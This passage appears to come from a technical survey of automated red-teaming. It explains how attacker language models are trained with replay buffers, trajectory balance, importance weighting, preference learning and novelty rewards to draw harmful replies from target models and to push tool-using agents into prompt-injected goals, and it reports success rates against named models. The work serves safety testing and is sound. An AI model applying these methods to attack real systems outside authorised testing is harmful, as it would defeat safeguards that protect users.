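| | TBA | 64 | 2.9 | 0.49 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 1 | 37.4 | 0.32 | 100.0% |
| | TBA, *m* = 0.6, 130,000 entries | 8 | 5.7 | 0.35 | 98.1% |
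| | TBA, *m* = 0.5, 150,000 entries | 8 | 5.7 | 0.37 | 94.8% |

TBA finished about seven times as fast in its smallest GPT-2 run and in both Llama runs, but it used more processors. A Llama run used 45.6 processor-hours across eight processors, compared with 37.4 for the original. The smallest GPT-2 run used less computation than the original, at 6.8 processor-hours instead of 11.9.

With GPT-2, TBA's attacks were clearly less varied than the original system's, though adding processes that write attacks restored part of that variety. With Llama, TBA's attacks were slightly more varied but succeeded less often. TBA differs from the original system in its eviction rule, capacity, sampling and timing, so the comparison cannot show whether dropping the oldest attacks is better than dropping those with the lowest reward.

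The two Llama runs have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to the caption of the results table, variety rose and success fell because the larger buffer retains more old data. But the appendix shows that *m* also changed, from 0.6 to 0.5, so the trainer took fewer recent attacks and more from the rest of the buffer. Either change could have caused the difference. Separating their effects would take four runs, one for each combination of *m* and capacity, repeated with several seeds.

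Bartoldson and colleagues did vary *m* alone on a different task, summarising online posts. The trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries 67% of the time at *m* = 0.4, 82% at 0.5 and 80% at 0.6. For arithmetic problems, where training needed much more recent data, they used *m* = 0.95. Since the best value depends so much on the task, neither result is a good guide to red-teaming.

### Sampling by learning error

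Some attacks have more to teach than others, and the reward is a poor guide to which. A puzzle that the attacker already writes at the right rate has a high reward but offers little to learn. *Prioritised replay*, which Schaul and colleagues introduced in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2016), favours items on which the model currently makes a large error. In trajectory balance, the error for an attack *x* is the gap

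$$\delta(x)=\log R(x)-\log Z-\log p_\theta(x)$$

where *R* is the reward, $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the attacker writes *x*, and *Z* is a learned constant that turns rewards into probabilities. A positive gap means that the attacker writes *x* too rarely for its reward.

With $p_i$ for the size of the error on attack *i*, prioritised replay draws it from a buffer of *N* with probability

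$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

and multiplies its effect on the model by the correction weight

$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N\,P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

If α is 0, sampling is uniform, and larger values make items with large errors more likely to be drawn. The weight reduces the effect of items that the rule draws too often. At β = 1, the average update is the same as under uniform sampling, and at β = 0 the weight has no effect. Schaul and colleagues gradually raised β to 1 during training, and divided every weight by the largest one so that weighting could only make updates smaller.

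Suppose the squared gap is 0.1 for each puzzle, 0.5 for each story and 4 for each translation request. With these as the priorities and α = 1, puzzles make up 18% of the draws, stories 32% and translation requests 51%. The weights at β = 1 are 3.95, 0.79 and 0.10, which return the families' influence to 70%, 25% and 5%. At β = 0.5, their influence is 44%, 36% and 20%. Prioritizing still helps under full correction because the trainer learns from each translation request in about ten times as many steps, each a tenth as large, which makes the updates steadier.

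The correction weights correct for departures from uniform sampling of the buffer, so they can't account for attacks that a filter or an eviction rule has removed. Trajectory balance can reach its optimum without these weights.

Large errors can also come from wrong scores. If the judge mistakes a refusal for a success, the attack gets a high stored reward even though the attacker rarely writes it, so the gap is large and the rule replays it often. A correctly scored translation request that the attacker rarely writes produces the same kind of gap. Rerunning a sample of the most frequently replayed attacks and scoring the new replies with a second judge would show how many of the stored rewards are correct.

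*Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* (Kim, Choi et al., 2024) compared prioritizing replay by reward with prioritizing it by error, using trajectory balance on problems outside red-teaming. In one problem, a model had to find the high-reward points hidden behind low-reward regions of an artificial grid. The two-dimensional version had 2,601 such points and the four-dimensional version had 1,296.

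| Training data | Found, two dimensions | Found, four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Current model only | 734 | 17 |
| With replay by reward | 2,165 | 120 |
| With replay by error | 2,055 | 47 |
| With a teacher, no replay | 2,453 | 247 |

Replay by reward did better here, but replay by error did better on a problem with 25 separate peaks. On a measure that penalises missed peaks, where 0 is ideal, training only on the current model's samples scored 18.3, replay by reward 12.1 and replay by error 1.8. The two priorities performed about equally on three of four tasks in designing molecules and genetic sequences, and replay by error did better on the fourth, which was the largest. In the grid problem, the runs with replay made twice as many updates as those without it, so some of their advantage may come from the extra training.

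### Adding a teacher

Both priorities can only select attacks that are already in the buffer. Kim and colleagues therefore train a second model, the *teacher*, to produce samples on which the main model, the *student*, has a large error. The teacher can generalise from these errors to samples that neither model has produced before. Its reward weights an error 20 times as heavily when the student produces a sample too rarely as when it produces one too often. On some tasks, the teacher's reward also includes part of the student's reward, to steer the teacher away from low-reward samples.

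On the grids, the teacher and the student each supplied half of the training data. As the table above shows, together they found more points than either form of replay, with half as many updates to the student and the same number of reward calculations. Adding the student's reward to the teacher's made little difference in two dimensions, but in four dimensions it reduced the number of points found from 247 to 86. It helped on one of the genetic-sequence tasks.

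For the molecule and sequence tasks, Kim and colleagues took half of the data from a prioritised buffer, a third from the current student and a sixth from the teacher. With this mixture, the student found more good designs than on-policy training did on all four tasks. On the largest task, it also beat both forms of replay without a teacher on every measure they report. On another task, one of the three measures was about the same with or without the teacher. They chose the ratio by judging each task, giving the buffer a large share where new samples took a lot of resources to score and the teacher a large share where exploration was hardest.

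Kim and colleagues suggest that their method could also be used for automated red-teaming. The teacher would then be a second language model trained alongside the attacker, and the target and judge would have to process its attacks as well as the attacker's. A new risk is that the teacher, which learns to seek large errors, could find new mistakes by the judge, whereas replay by error can only repeat past ones.

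### Buffers organised by type

Replay alone does not make an attacker cover different kinds of harm. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained attackers with trajectory balance and a replay buffer, but the attackers still settled on attacks that were easy to discover. In the paper's examples for one small target, six differently worded attacks all ask how to find someone's home or current location. The average cosine distance between such attacks can be fairly high even though they all belong to the same category. To counter this, Yun and colleagues retrain the target during the run and clear the buffer each time.

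Another remedy is to reserve space for each type of attack. This idea comes from *quality-diversity* algorithms, a branch of evolutionary computing. These algorithms keep an *archive*, usually a grid whose axes describe how solutions differ, and search for the best solution for each cell. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to language models, using a grid with the category of harm on one axis and the style of attack, such as role play, on the other. A language model rewrites an attack from the archive, and the new version replaces the one in its cell if a judge considers it more effective. New versions can then be rewritten in turn. Rainbow Teaming does not train an attacker, so its output is the archive.

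Wang and colleagues divide a replay buffer into a similar grid, with a small buffer for each combination of harm category and attack style. A new attack enters the cell for its judged category and style if there is room. If the cell is full, the new attack replaces the entry with the lowest harm score, but only if its own score is higher. To replay an attack, the trainer first picks a cell and then draws from it, favoring more harmful attacks. In the recipe example, 1,000 new puzzles could replace only other puzzles, so the translation requests would stay.

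Wang and colleagues also change what the attacker learns. Before it writes, they tell it which category *c* and style *s* to use, and they reward attack *x*, with reply *y*, by the average of

$$p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;r(x,y)$$

where *r* is the harm score and the other two terms are the judges' probabilities that the attack has the requested category and style. With scores of 0.9 for harm, 0.8 for category and 0.5 for style, the reward is 0.36. Several attackers divide the styles among them, and the trainer periodically reassigns each style, favouring the attackers that produce it most often.

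Wang and colleagues compared versions of the system on three smaller targets to see how much each part contributes. They scored each version by *coverage*, the share of cells containing at least one attack, and by the sum of the harm scores in the grid. The version with several attackers and an ordinary buffer did worst on both measures. Giving the attackers the grid buffer improved both, and adding the requested categories and styles improved both again. The full system, which also reassigns styles according to performance, did best. Of these changes, the switch to the grid buffer is the closest to a direct test of organising a buffer by type, because the training loss stayed the same.

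On three larger targets, they compared the full system with Lee and colleagues' method:

| Target | Coverage, Lee and colleagues | Coverage, full system | Total harm score, Lee and colleagues | Total harm score, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 97% | 89.0 | 101.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75% | 99% | 73.4 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 97% | 97.3 | 129.6 |

Most of the gain comes from filling more cells. If each cell counts one attack, the average attack (the total divided by the coverage) was about 5% weaker than Lee and colleagues' against Llama, about 2% weaker against Gemma and 8% stronger against Qwen. The buffer explains only part of the wider coverage. An attacker trained only on examples to follow a requested category and style, without reinforcement learning, already covered 75% to 83% of the cells. The comparison also favours Wang and colleagues' system because coverage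 is measured on the same grid that the system trains on.

### What a fixed grid leaves out

A grid can reward only the kinds of attack its designer thought of. Suppose the grid for the recipe assistant has ten styles, and the attacker finds an eleventh that works very well. The style judge has to choose from its list and, in the worst case, gives each style a probability of 0.1. With 0.95 for harm and 0.9 for category, the attack earns a reward of about 0.09. A much weaker puzzle, with 0.5 for harm and 0.9 for both category and style, earns 0.41.

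In a buffer like Wang and colleagues', the new attack might still survive, because the buffer ranks entries in a cell only by harm. It could even replace a real puzzle in the puzzle cell. But when the trainer replays it as a puzzle, its poor match with that style lowers its reward, and no instruction specifies the attack's actual style. The attacker therefore learns to avoid it even though the buffer keeps a copy. Measuring coverage wouldn't reveal this, because a grid can be full while a whole method of attack is missing from its list of styles.

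A grid also ignores differences within a cell. If each cell holds its ten most harmful attacks, all ten may be versions of the same puzzle unless a similarity check removes near-duplicates. Finer cells reduce this problem but create more combinations that the judge can confuse or for which no good attack exists. If the trainer picks cells with equal probability and 40 of 100 contain only weak attacks, those attacks make up about 40% of the replayed data.

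Developers can add a cell for attacks that the style judge can't place with confidence, and have people read a sample of them. When they find a new method, they can add it to the list of styles, relabel the log and rebuild the buffer. Part of the buffer can also hold a uniform random sample of the whole run, which the trainer can replay using the ordinary harm score. This gives attacks in unlisted styles some chance of earning their full reward.

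## Learning from old attacks without distorting the attacker

The trainer updates the attacker's weights using a batch of stored attacks. An older version of the attacker wrote these attacks, but algorithms such as GRPO assume that the current version just wrote them. The trainer can correct for the difference or use an objective that doesn't depend on which model wrote an attack.

### The bias and its correction

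A *policy gradient* is the direction of change in the weights that raises the average score fastest. For an attacker $p_\theta$ and a score *J*, it is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[J(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[J(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The trainer raises each attack's log-probability in proportion to its score, averaging these updates over attacks from the current attacker. If it instead averages over attacks from an older attacker, μ, it gives too much weight to attacks that μ generates more often than the current attacker does.

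In the recipe assistant's store, translation requests succeeded 50% of the time and word puzzles 18%. Suppose the old attacker wrote 4% translation requests and 96% puzzles, while the current one writes equal numbers of each. A single weight controls this choice. Raising it increases the log-probability of a translation request at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of a puzzle at the same rate. On fresh attacks, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.08, so training favours translation. On the old attacks, it is

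$$0.04\times0.50\times0.5-0.96\times0.18\times0.5\approx-0.076$$

and training favours puzzles, the worse method, because they account for most of the stored successes. Subtracting the average score first, much as GRPO does, restores the right direction. But the gradient is then only 0.012, about 15% of its proper size.

The correction comes from multiplying and dividing by μ. For any quantity *f*,

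$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[f(x)]=\sum_x \mu(x)\,\frac{p_\theta(x)}{\mu(x)}\,f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[w(x)f(x)],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_\theta(x)}{\mu(x)}$$

The weight *w* is the *importance ratio*. In the example, it is 12.5 for a translation request and 0.52 for a puzzle, and the weighted old attacks again give a gradient of 0.08. The correction works only if the old attacker μ could have written every attack that the current attacker can write. It also needs the old attacker's true probabilities, which depend on the sampling temperature.

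An attacker writes one token at a time, so *w* is a product of token ratios and can become extreme in long attacks. If every token is 2% more likely than before, *w* is $1.02^{50}$, or 2.7, after 50 tokens and about 52 after 200. If every token is 2% less likely, *w* is 0.018 after 200 tokens. In a batch of 128 attacks, one with a *w* of 52 would have 29% of the total weight if all the others had a *w* of 1.

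Ratios also spread when the shifts vary, though shifts that all go in one direction are the extreme case. Suppose the token ratios average 1 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average squared ratio of an attack with *T* tokens is then $1.01^T$, and dividing the number of attacks by this average gives the *effective sample size*. A thousand stored attacks are equivalent to about 608 fresh ones at 50 tokens, 137 at 200 tokens, and seven for conversations in which the attacker writes 500 tokens.

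A perfect correction removes the bias from replaying old attacks, but it also removes the attacker's chance to relearn a forgotten method from them. On average, the weighted old attacks produce the same update as fresh ones would. For example, if the attacker has almost stopped writing translation requests, the ratios for old translation requests are close to zero, and replaying them has almost no effect.

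### Clipping

PPO and GRPO avoid extreme weights by using a separate ratio for each token and limiting its effect. With $r_t$ for the ratio of token *t* and *A* for the attack's advantage, they maximise the average of

$$\min\big(r_tA,\;\operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where clip replaces a ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. A common value of ε is 0.2. Once a token from a successful attack has become more than 1.2 times as likely as it was, it has no further effect on the update. A token from a failed attack stops counting when its ratio falls below 0.8.

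Clipping reduces variance but adds bias. Updates are steadier because a few stored attacks can no longer keep pushing the attacker in the same direction. However, the update is no longer the average over the current attacker's own attacks. The limits also work on one side only, so a token from a failed attack that has become five times as likely keeps its full weight of 5.

Clipping can miss gradual drift. In the attack of 200 tokens above, every token ratio is 1.02, well inside the limits, so each token counts almost as if the current attacker had written it. But the current attacker is 52 times as likely to produce the whole attack as the version that wrote it. A token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token, but not for the chance that the current attacker would have reached that point in the text. A developer who logs only the share of clipped tokens would see zero. The drift does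 show up in the sum of the logarithms of the ratios, which is 3.96.

PPO and GRPO normally apply clipping over a few updates on a batch that the attacker has just written, so all the ratios start at 1. With a replay buffer, many ratios are outside the clipping limits before the first update. A token from an old success has no effect if its ratio is already 1.5, and a tenth of the normal effect if its ratio is 0.1. Adding a replay buffer to GRPO without other changes may therefore achieve little, because many old successes would have little or no effect on training.

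### Staleness in asynchronous training

Asynchronous training is faster, but the trainer learns from somewhat stale attacks. A model writes an attack token by token, while the trainer can calculate the probabilities of all the attack's tokens in one pass, so writing is usually slower. TBA runs both at once. If the two processes exchange attacks and weights every *k* updates, a recent attack can be up to 2*k* − 1 updates old. Even with *k* = 1 and no older attacks in the batch, the trainer learns from attacks that are one update behind.

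How much stale data harms training depends on the objective. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Noukhovitch and colleagues that it can make models trained by online DPO worse. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model to prefer the better of two outputs, and the online version keeps generating new pairs. TBA uses trajectory balance instead. In arithmetic, it was 1.8% more accurate than asynchronous online DPO and trained 1.5 times as fast. When TBA was used to train a model of 410 million parameters to summarise online posts, the model's summaries beat the reference summaries 86% of the time. PPO, which used fresh data, also reached 86%, and another on-policy method reached 82%.

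TBA's summaries were worst with the smallest share of recent samples, so these results don't show that old data are as good as new. TBA also compares more outputs per prompt than similar methods, for example 20 instead of 4, so its advantage may not come from the objective alone.

### Deriving trajectory balance

Trajectory balance starts from the distribution of attacks that the attacker should produce. If each attack is to appear in proportion to its reward *R*, the target distribution is

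$$p^*(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x R(x)$$

where *Z*, the *normalising constant*, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If only three attacks exist, with rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, then *Z* is 2.1, and the attacker should write them 43%, 33% and 24% of the time.

Setting $p_\theta(x)=R(x)/Z$ and taking logarithms gives $\log Z+\log p_\theta(x)-\log R(x)=0$. The loss is the square of the left-hand side:

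$$L(x)=\big(\log Z+\log p_\theta(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2$$

This is the square of the gap δ that a trainer can use to prioritise replay. There are too many possible attacks to add up their rewards, so Lee and colleagues learn the total, *Z*, along with the attacker's weights. Models that learn in this way to sample in proportion to a reward are called *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets.

The equation has to hold for each attack separately, whichever model wrote it. Under a behaviour policy μ, the average loss is

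$$\sum_x \mu(x)\,\delta(x)^2$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so if μ gives every attack some probability, the sum is zero only when every gap is zero and the attacker matches the target distribution. If the attacker can fit that distribution, changing μ changes the weights of the terms but not the solution, so trajectory balance needs no importance ratio.

On fresh attacks, the average gradient of this loss points in the same direction as a policy gradient that reduces the KL divergence between the attacker and the target distribution. The two methods differ on old attacks. If the attacker writes a translation request at a hundredth of its probability under the target distribution, the gap is log 100, or about 4.6. Replaying the request with this loss then raises its probability strongly, whereas an importance-weighted policy gradient would multiply its update by a ratio close to zero.

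### What the buffer still decides

A language model gives every token some probability, so in theory its buffer could come to contain any attack. In practice, Lee and colleagues trained for 5,000 updates on 128 attacks each, or 640,000 in total, about half of them replays. Their attacker, GPT-2, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which can form about $10^{94}$ different texts of 20 tokens. The equation is therefore checked on only a tiny fraction of these texts. For the rest, the attacker's probabilities depend on how it generalises from the attacks it was trained on.

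An attacker with limited capacity can't satisfy the equation everywhere, so the contents of the buffer determine where the squared error is small. Suppose long puzzles earn eight times the reward of short ones, while short translation requests earn eight times the reward of long ones. An ideal attacker would make 89% of its puzzles long and 89% of its translation requests short. A small attacker might learn a single preference for length and apply it to both.

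If puzzles make up 90% of the buffer, and half the attacks of each kind are long, the error is smallest when the small attacker makes 84% of its attacks long. That is close to the ideal for puzzles, but it leaves only 16% of translation requests short. If the buffer held equal numbers of puzzles and translation requests, the attacker would make half of each long. Filling the buffer mostly with puzzles therefore makes the attacker better at puzzles and worse at translation requests, even though the rewards are the same.

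### Retraining on stored successes

Lee and colleagues found that an attacker trained with replay can be much weaker than the attacks stored during its training. They trained one against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model with safety training, and only 11.57% of the finished attacker's prompts succeeded. The same method had worked well against GPT-2 and Dolly, which have little or no safety training. Lee and colleagues suspect that successes against a safer target are too rare to guide the attacker's training.

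Their second stage sets the trained attacker aside and returns to the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They train this model to maximise

$$\sum_{x\in D}\log p_\theta(x)$$

where *D* is the collection of stored prompts that passed the filters for harm and fluency. Every prompt in *D* counts equally, even if its reward was much lower than another's. Training needs no new replies from the target. Against Gemma-2b-it, the success rate rose to 85.16%.

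They also tried the same attackers' prompts on ten models that the attackers had not trained against. The table includes three of these models and two on-policy methods, REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient algorithm) and PPO with a reward for novelty.

| Training method | Gemma-2b-it (training target) | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% | 0% | 90.81% |
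| PPO with novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trajectory balance, first stage | 11.57% | 5.15% | 13.21% | 43.64% |
| Both stages | 85.16% | 27.39% | 52.01% | 66.63% |

REINFORCE did best against its own target but wrote almost the same prompt every time. That prompt also worked on Mistral but failed completely on the other nine models. The attacker trained in both stages succeeded against all ten, at rates between 23% and 77%.

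The second stage works because the store collects successful attacks from the whole run. It held 9,021 prompts for Llama-2-7b-chat, against which PPO with a novelty reward had found none. These were only about 3% of the roughly 320,000 new attacks in a run at the standard settings, too few to make the attacker reliable but enough to train another one. The first stage took almost 42 hours and the second about two, compared with more than four days for PPO and more than five for REINFORCE.

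Retraining copies the filters' biases into the attacker. If the fluency filter rejects long attacks, the new attacker learns to write short ones, and if the judge mistakes some refusals for successes, the attacker learns to provoke those refusals. Llama Guard both selected the stored prompts and scored the final attacks, so some of the improvement may come from the same errors at both stages.

Another risk is that the attacker memorises the stored attacks through repetition. The second stage used batches of 2,048 prompts for 1,000 steps, so for Llama-2-7b-chat the attacker trained on each of the 9,021 prompts about 227 times. Counting near-duplicates between the new attacks and the stored ones would show how much of the attacker's output is copied.

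The models are also small and old by current standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the version that wrote most of these attacks has 124 million parameters. The largest target in training had 8 billion parameters. Replacing the attacker with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model improved both success and variety, which is encouraging, but the success rates are weak evidence of how well the method would work against today's much stronger targets.

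### Removing the normalising constant

Kwon and colleagues attribute the instability of trajectory balance to its estimate of *Z* and to noisy rewards. Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, addresses both.

An error in the estimate of *Z* does more harm on replayed attacks than on fresh ones. If the estimate of log *Z* is too low by 3, every attack seems about 20 times rarer than it should be, and training pushes up the probability of everything in the batch. On fresh attacks, these errors cancel out on average and only add noise, because the attacker can't raise the probabilities of all its own attacks at once. On replayed attacks they don't cancel, so the attacker imitates the buffer if the estimate is too low and moves away from it if the estimate is too high.

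Kwon and colleagues found that trajectory balance can be sensitive to the estimate's starting value. In a test that built molecules from ten fragments, with about ten billion possible sequences, the method failed to converge when the estimate started at 0 but converged when it started at 10.

Stable-GFlowNet compares two attacks at a time:

$$L(x_1,x_2)=\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2$$

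If one attack has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write the higher-reward attack twice as often. *Z* is the same for both attacks, so it cancels out. Each batch has eight new attacks and four from the buffer, and the trainer compares all pairs. This takes hardly any extra time, because the models still process each attack only once.

A second part of the method, a *noise mask*, ignores any pair for which

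$$|\log R(x_1)-\log R(x_2)|\le\sigma$$

With σ = 0.5, it drops pairs whose rewards differ by less than a factor of about 1.65, because chance variation in the target's replies or the judge's scores could explain a difference that small.

The mask leaves the optimum unchanged as long as chains of remaining pairs connect all the attacks. Suppose three attacks have log rewards of 0, −0.3 and −1. The mask drops the comparison between the first two, but each is still compared with the third, which fixes their proportions. In a test on a small grid with four peaks and noisy rewards, the model standing in for the attacker learned the right distribution when σ was 2 or less and every batch stayed connected. It learned more slowly at σ = 3, when only about 60% of batches were connected, and failed at higher values.

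However, the mask selects pairs by their measured rewards, which are noisy. If two attacks have the same true reward and each measured log reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, the pair still passes about 24% of the time at σ = 0.5. In the pairs that pass, the measured log rewards differ by about 0.7 on average. The mask removes about half of the summed false differences, but the ones it keeps are the largest.

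Kwon and colleagues also compared the pairwise loss with simpler ways to avoid estimating *Z*. They counted the distinct successful attacks among 1,024 attacks by grouping similar ones.

| Loss | Distinct successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned *Z* | 67 | 85.8% |
| Mean of the batch in place of *Z* | 106 | 91.4% |
| Median of the batch in place of *Z* | 110 | 86.7% |
| Pairwise | 108 | 82.9% |
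| Pairwise with noise mask | 121 | 92.2% |

All the alternatives found many more distinct attacks than the learned constant did. The pairwise form itself added nothing, because the squared difference averaged over all pairs in a batch is exactly twice the variance of the gaps. The pairwise loss and the batch mean, which TBA already used, therefore produce the same gradient apart from a factor of two. The difference between success rates of 91.4% and 82.9% must come from chance, from that factor or from some detail of the code, and it is almost as large as the mask's apparent benefit.

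In the main comparison, the full system found 134 distinct attacks at a success rate of 92.55%, while trajectory balance with a learned *Z* found 17.67 at 93.75%, both averaged over three runs. Much of this gain comes from a change to the fluency term. Kwon and colleagues replaced the reference model's probability with a rule that sets the reward to zero if the attack's seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average. With a learned *Z*, this change alone raised the count from 14 to 67. Removing *Z* then raised it to 108, and adding the mask raised it to 121. But the evidence for the mask is weak, because the full system's count differed by more than that last gain between the main comparison (134) and another one (107).

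The baseline also lacked the retraining on stored prompts that made a large difference for Lee and colleagues. The attacker and target were again small, with 1.5 billion parameters each. The experiments still give good reason to avoid a learned *Z*, and subtracting the batch mean is the simplest way to do so.

### Learning from a fixed store

*Offline* learning uses a fixed store of trajectories. It doesn't require new episodes, but the attacker can't try out anything it learns. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, use it to train TrajRed, an attacker that writes prompt injections for tool-using agents. They combined 559 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal with each of six templates. For each combination, they had the untrained attacker write ten versions of the template, then ran the target agent on every version, for a total of about 33,500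 runs.

The score measures how far an attack got. Each goal has a reference list of tool calls that would achieve it, and the score is the share of that list the agent carried out, in order, before the first missing call. For example, if a goal needs four calls and INJECTION-1 gets the agent to make the first three while INJECTION-2 gets it to make only the first, their scores are 0.75 and 0.25. Neither attack succeeded, but INJECTION-1 is the better example.

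Zhu and Yang formed 16,143 preference pairs from attacks with the same task, goal and template. With $y^+$ for the better attack, $y^-$ for the worse one and ΔR for the difference in their scores, the loss for a pair is

$$-\Delta R\,\log\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to the attacker's changes. This is DPO with a weight of ΔR. Training makes the better attack more likely relative to the worse one. It needs no importance ratio because it compares two stored attacks and does not average over the attacker's current output.

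On new combinations of tasks and goals, the results for different ways of training were:

| Training | Attack success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Imitating successful attacks | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Preferring successes to failures | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| TrajRed | 41.8% | 46.6% |

Imitation didn't help here, although it had greatly improved the attacker of Lee and colleagues. The source of the stored attacks probably explains the difference. Lee and colleagues imitated attacks found by a search that had run for thousands of updates. TrajRed's successes came from the same untrained model that then imitated them, so it learned little that it couldn't already do. Comparisons with failures added the missing information. This is further evidence for keeping failed attacks, and partial progress helps to rank them.

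The score gap also introduces biases. Zhu and Yang drop pairs with a gap below 0.1 to avoid noisy comparisons. But for a goal that needs ten calls or fewer, any two different scores are at least 0.1 apart, so the rule removes only ties. The weights also favour short goals, because one extra call raises the score by 1 if the goal needs a single call but by only 0.25 if it needs four. The attacker may therefore learn most from the simplest goals. Repeating each run a few times would show which gaps are more than noise.

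The test is also limited because Zhu and Yang split the data by pairs of task and goal, so a goal in the test set will usually have appeared in training with another task. The results show that the attacker can handle new pairs, but leave open whether it can handle new goals.

A fixed store can also come from a stronger attacker. In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe a system for testing coding assistants in multi-turn conversations. They collected conversations in which DeepSeek V3, a large language model, drew unsafe replies from various targets. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on these conversations.

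| Target | DeepSeek V3 as attacker | Trained Llama 3.1 8B as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 91% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 85% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 74% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66% | 58% |

The small attacker nearly matched the large one on average, but it fell furthest behind on the most resistant target. Successes against such a target are rarer, so the store may have held fewer examples of them. Without results for the small attacker before training, it is unclear how much the stored conversations improved it.

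Horal and colleagues also used reinforcement learning without changing the attacker's own weights. A small network reads the conversation and produces a few vectors, which are added before the attacker's input to steer its next message. This limits how far training can distort the attacker, but the gains were small. Training on a mixture of targets raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 37.75% to 43%, while training on them in a planned order lowered it to 36.25%. These figures are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests that each comes from 400 conversations. With that sample size, differences this small could be due to chance.

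## Using stored attacks to reward new ones

Old attacks can shape an attacker's training even if it never trains on them again. The trainer can keep them as a *memory* and add a *novelty reward* to the judge's score of each new attack, based on how much the attack differs from those in memory. The attacker learns only from new attacks, so the trainer doesn't need to correct for old data. However, the reward depends on the memory, which changes with every batch.

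### Text overlap and embedding similarity

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, took this idea from research on agents that earn a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. They argue that an entropy bonus is not enough to prevent mode collapse, because an attacker can keep choosing at random among a few attacks it has already tried. They therefore add two novelty terms to the reward. With *M* for the memory and φ for an embedding, these are

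$$B_{\text{text}}(x)=-\sum_{n}\text{BLEU}_n(x,M),\qquad B_{\text{emb}}(x)=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x'\in M}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

BLEU is roughly the share of the attack's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the stored attacks, so the first term penalises reused phrases. The second penalises similar content in different words. Hong and colleagues write the second term as a sum, but later papers describe it as an average. A sum would grow with the memory and eventually outweigh the judge's score. The memory holds every attack written during the run, including failures.

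With GPT-2 as both attacker and target, this method drew about as many toxic replies as ordinary reinforcement learning, but with much more varied attacks. Against two instruction-tuned targets, it also drew more toxic replies, probably because wider exploration found better attacks. However, the study measured variety by text overlap and embedding distance, the same two measures used to reward the attacker.

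### Comparing with the nearest attacks

If all embeddings have length 1, an attack's average cosine similarity to the memory equals the dot product of its embedding with the memory's mean embedding. The second term therefore compares each attack with a single point, and the attacker can earn a high reward by moving away from that point and then staying where it is. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues plotted the embeddings, the curiosity-driven attacker's output extended mainly in one direction, while the output of their own method, DiveR-CT, covered the space more evenly.

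DiveR-CT averages only over the *k* = 16 stored attacks most similar to the new one. Suppose the attacker for the recipe assistant writes a translation request, ATTACK-5. Of the 1,000 attacks in memory, 16 have a similarity of 0.5 to ATTACK-5 and the rest have a similarity of 0.2. The table gives the novelty of ATTACK-5, defined here as 1 minus the average similarity, as exact copies of it enter the memory.

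| Copies in memory | Average over all | 16 nearest | Single nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

When novelty is averaged over all stored attacks, ATTACK-5 loses half its novelty only once copies of it make up half the memory. Zhao and colleagues generated 512,000 attacks per run, so late in a run the attacker could repeat one unusual attack thousands of times and lose almost no novelty. When novelty is measured against only the 16 nearest neighbours, it is gone after 16 copies, whatever the size of the memory.

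The DiveR-CT paper tested different values of *k* with the rest of the method unchanged. Averaging over all attacks gave the highest average embedding distance (0.411, compared with 0.391 for *k* = 16), as expected, since that attacker was trained on almost exactly this quantity. It did worse than *k* = 16 on the other three measures of variety. Using a single neighbour was also slightly worse than using 16 on most measures, but many of these gaps were no larger than the variation between runs. Adding the 16-neighbour term to the curiosity-driven method raised an embedding-based estimate of the number of distinct attacks from 0.083 to 0.102 at similar success rates, compared with 0.128 for the full DiveR-CT.

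### Choosing what the memory contains

Suppose the attacker writes 100 copies of ATTACK-5, then 500 unrelated attacks with a similarity of 0.2 to it, and then ATTACK-5 once more. Its novelty depends on which attacks the developer has kept:

| Memory | Average over all | 16 nearest | Single nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (1,600 attacks) | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
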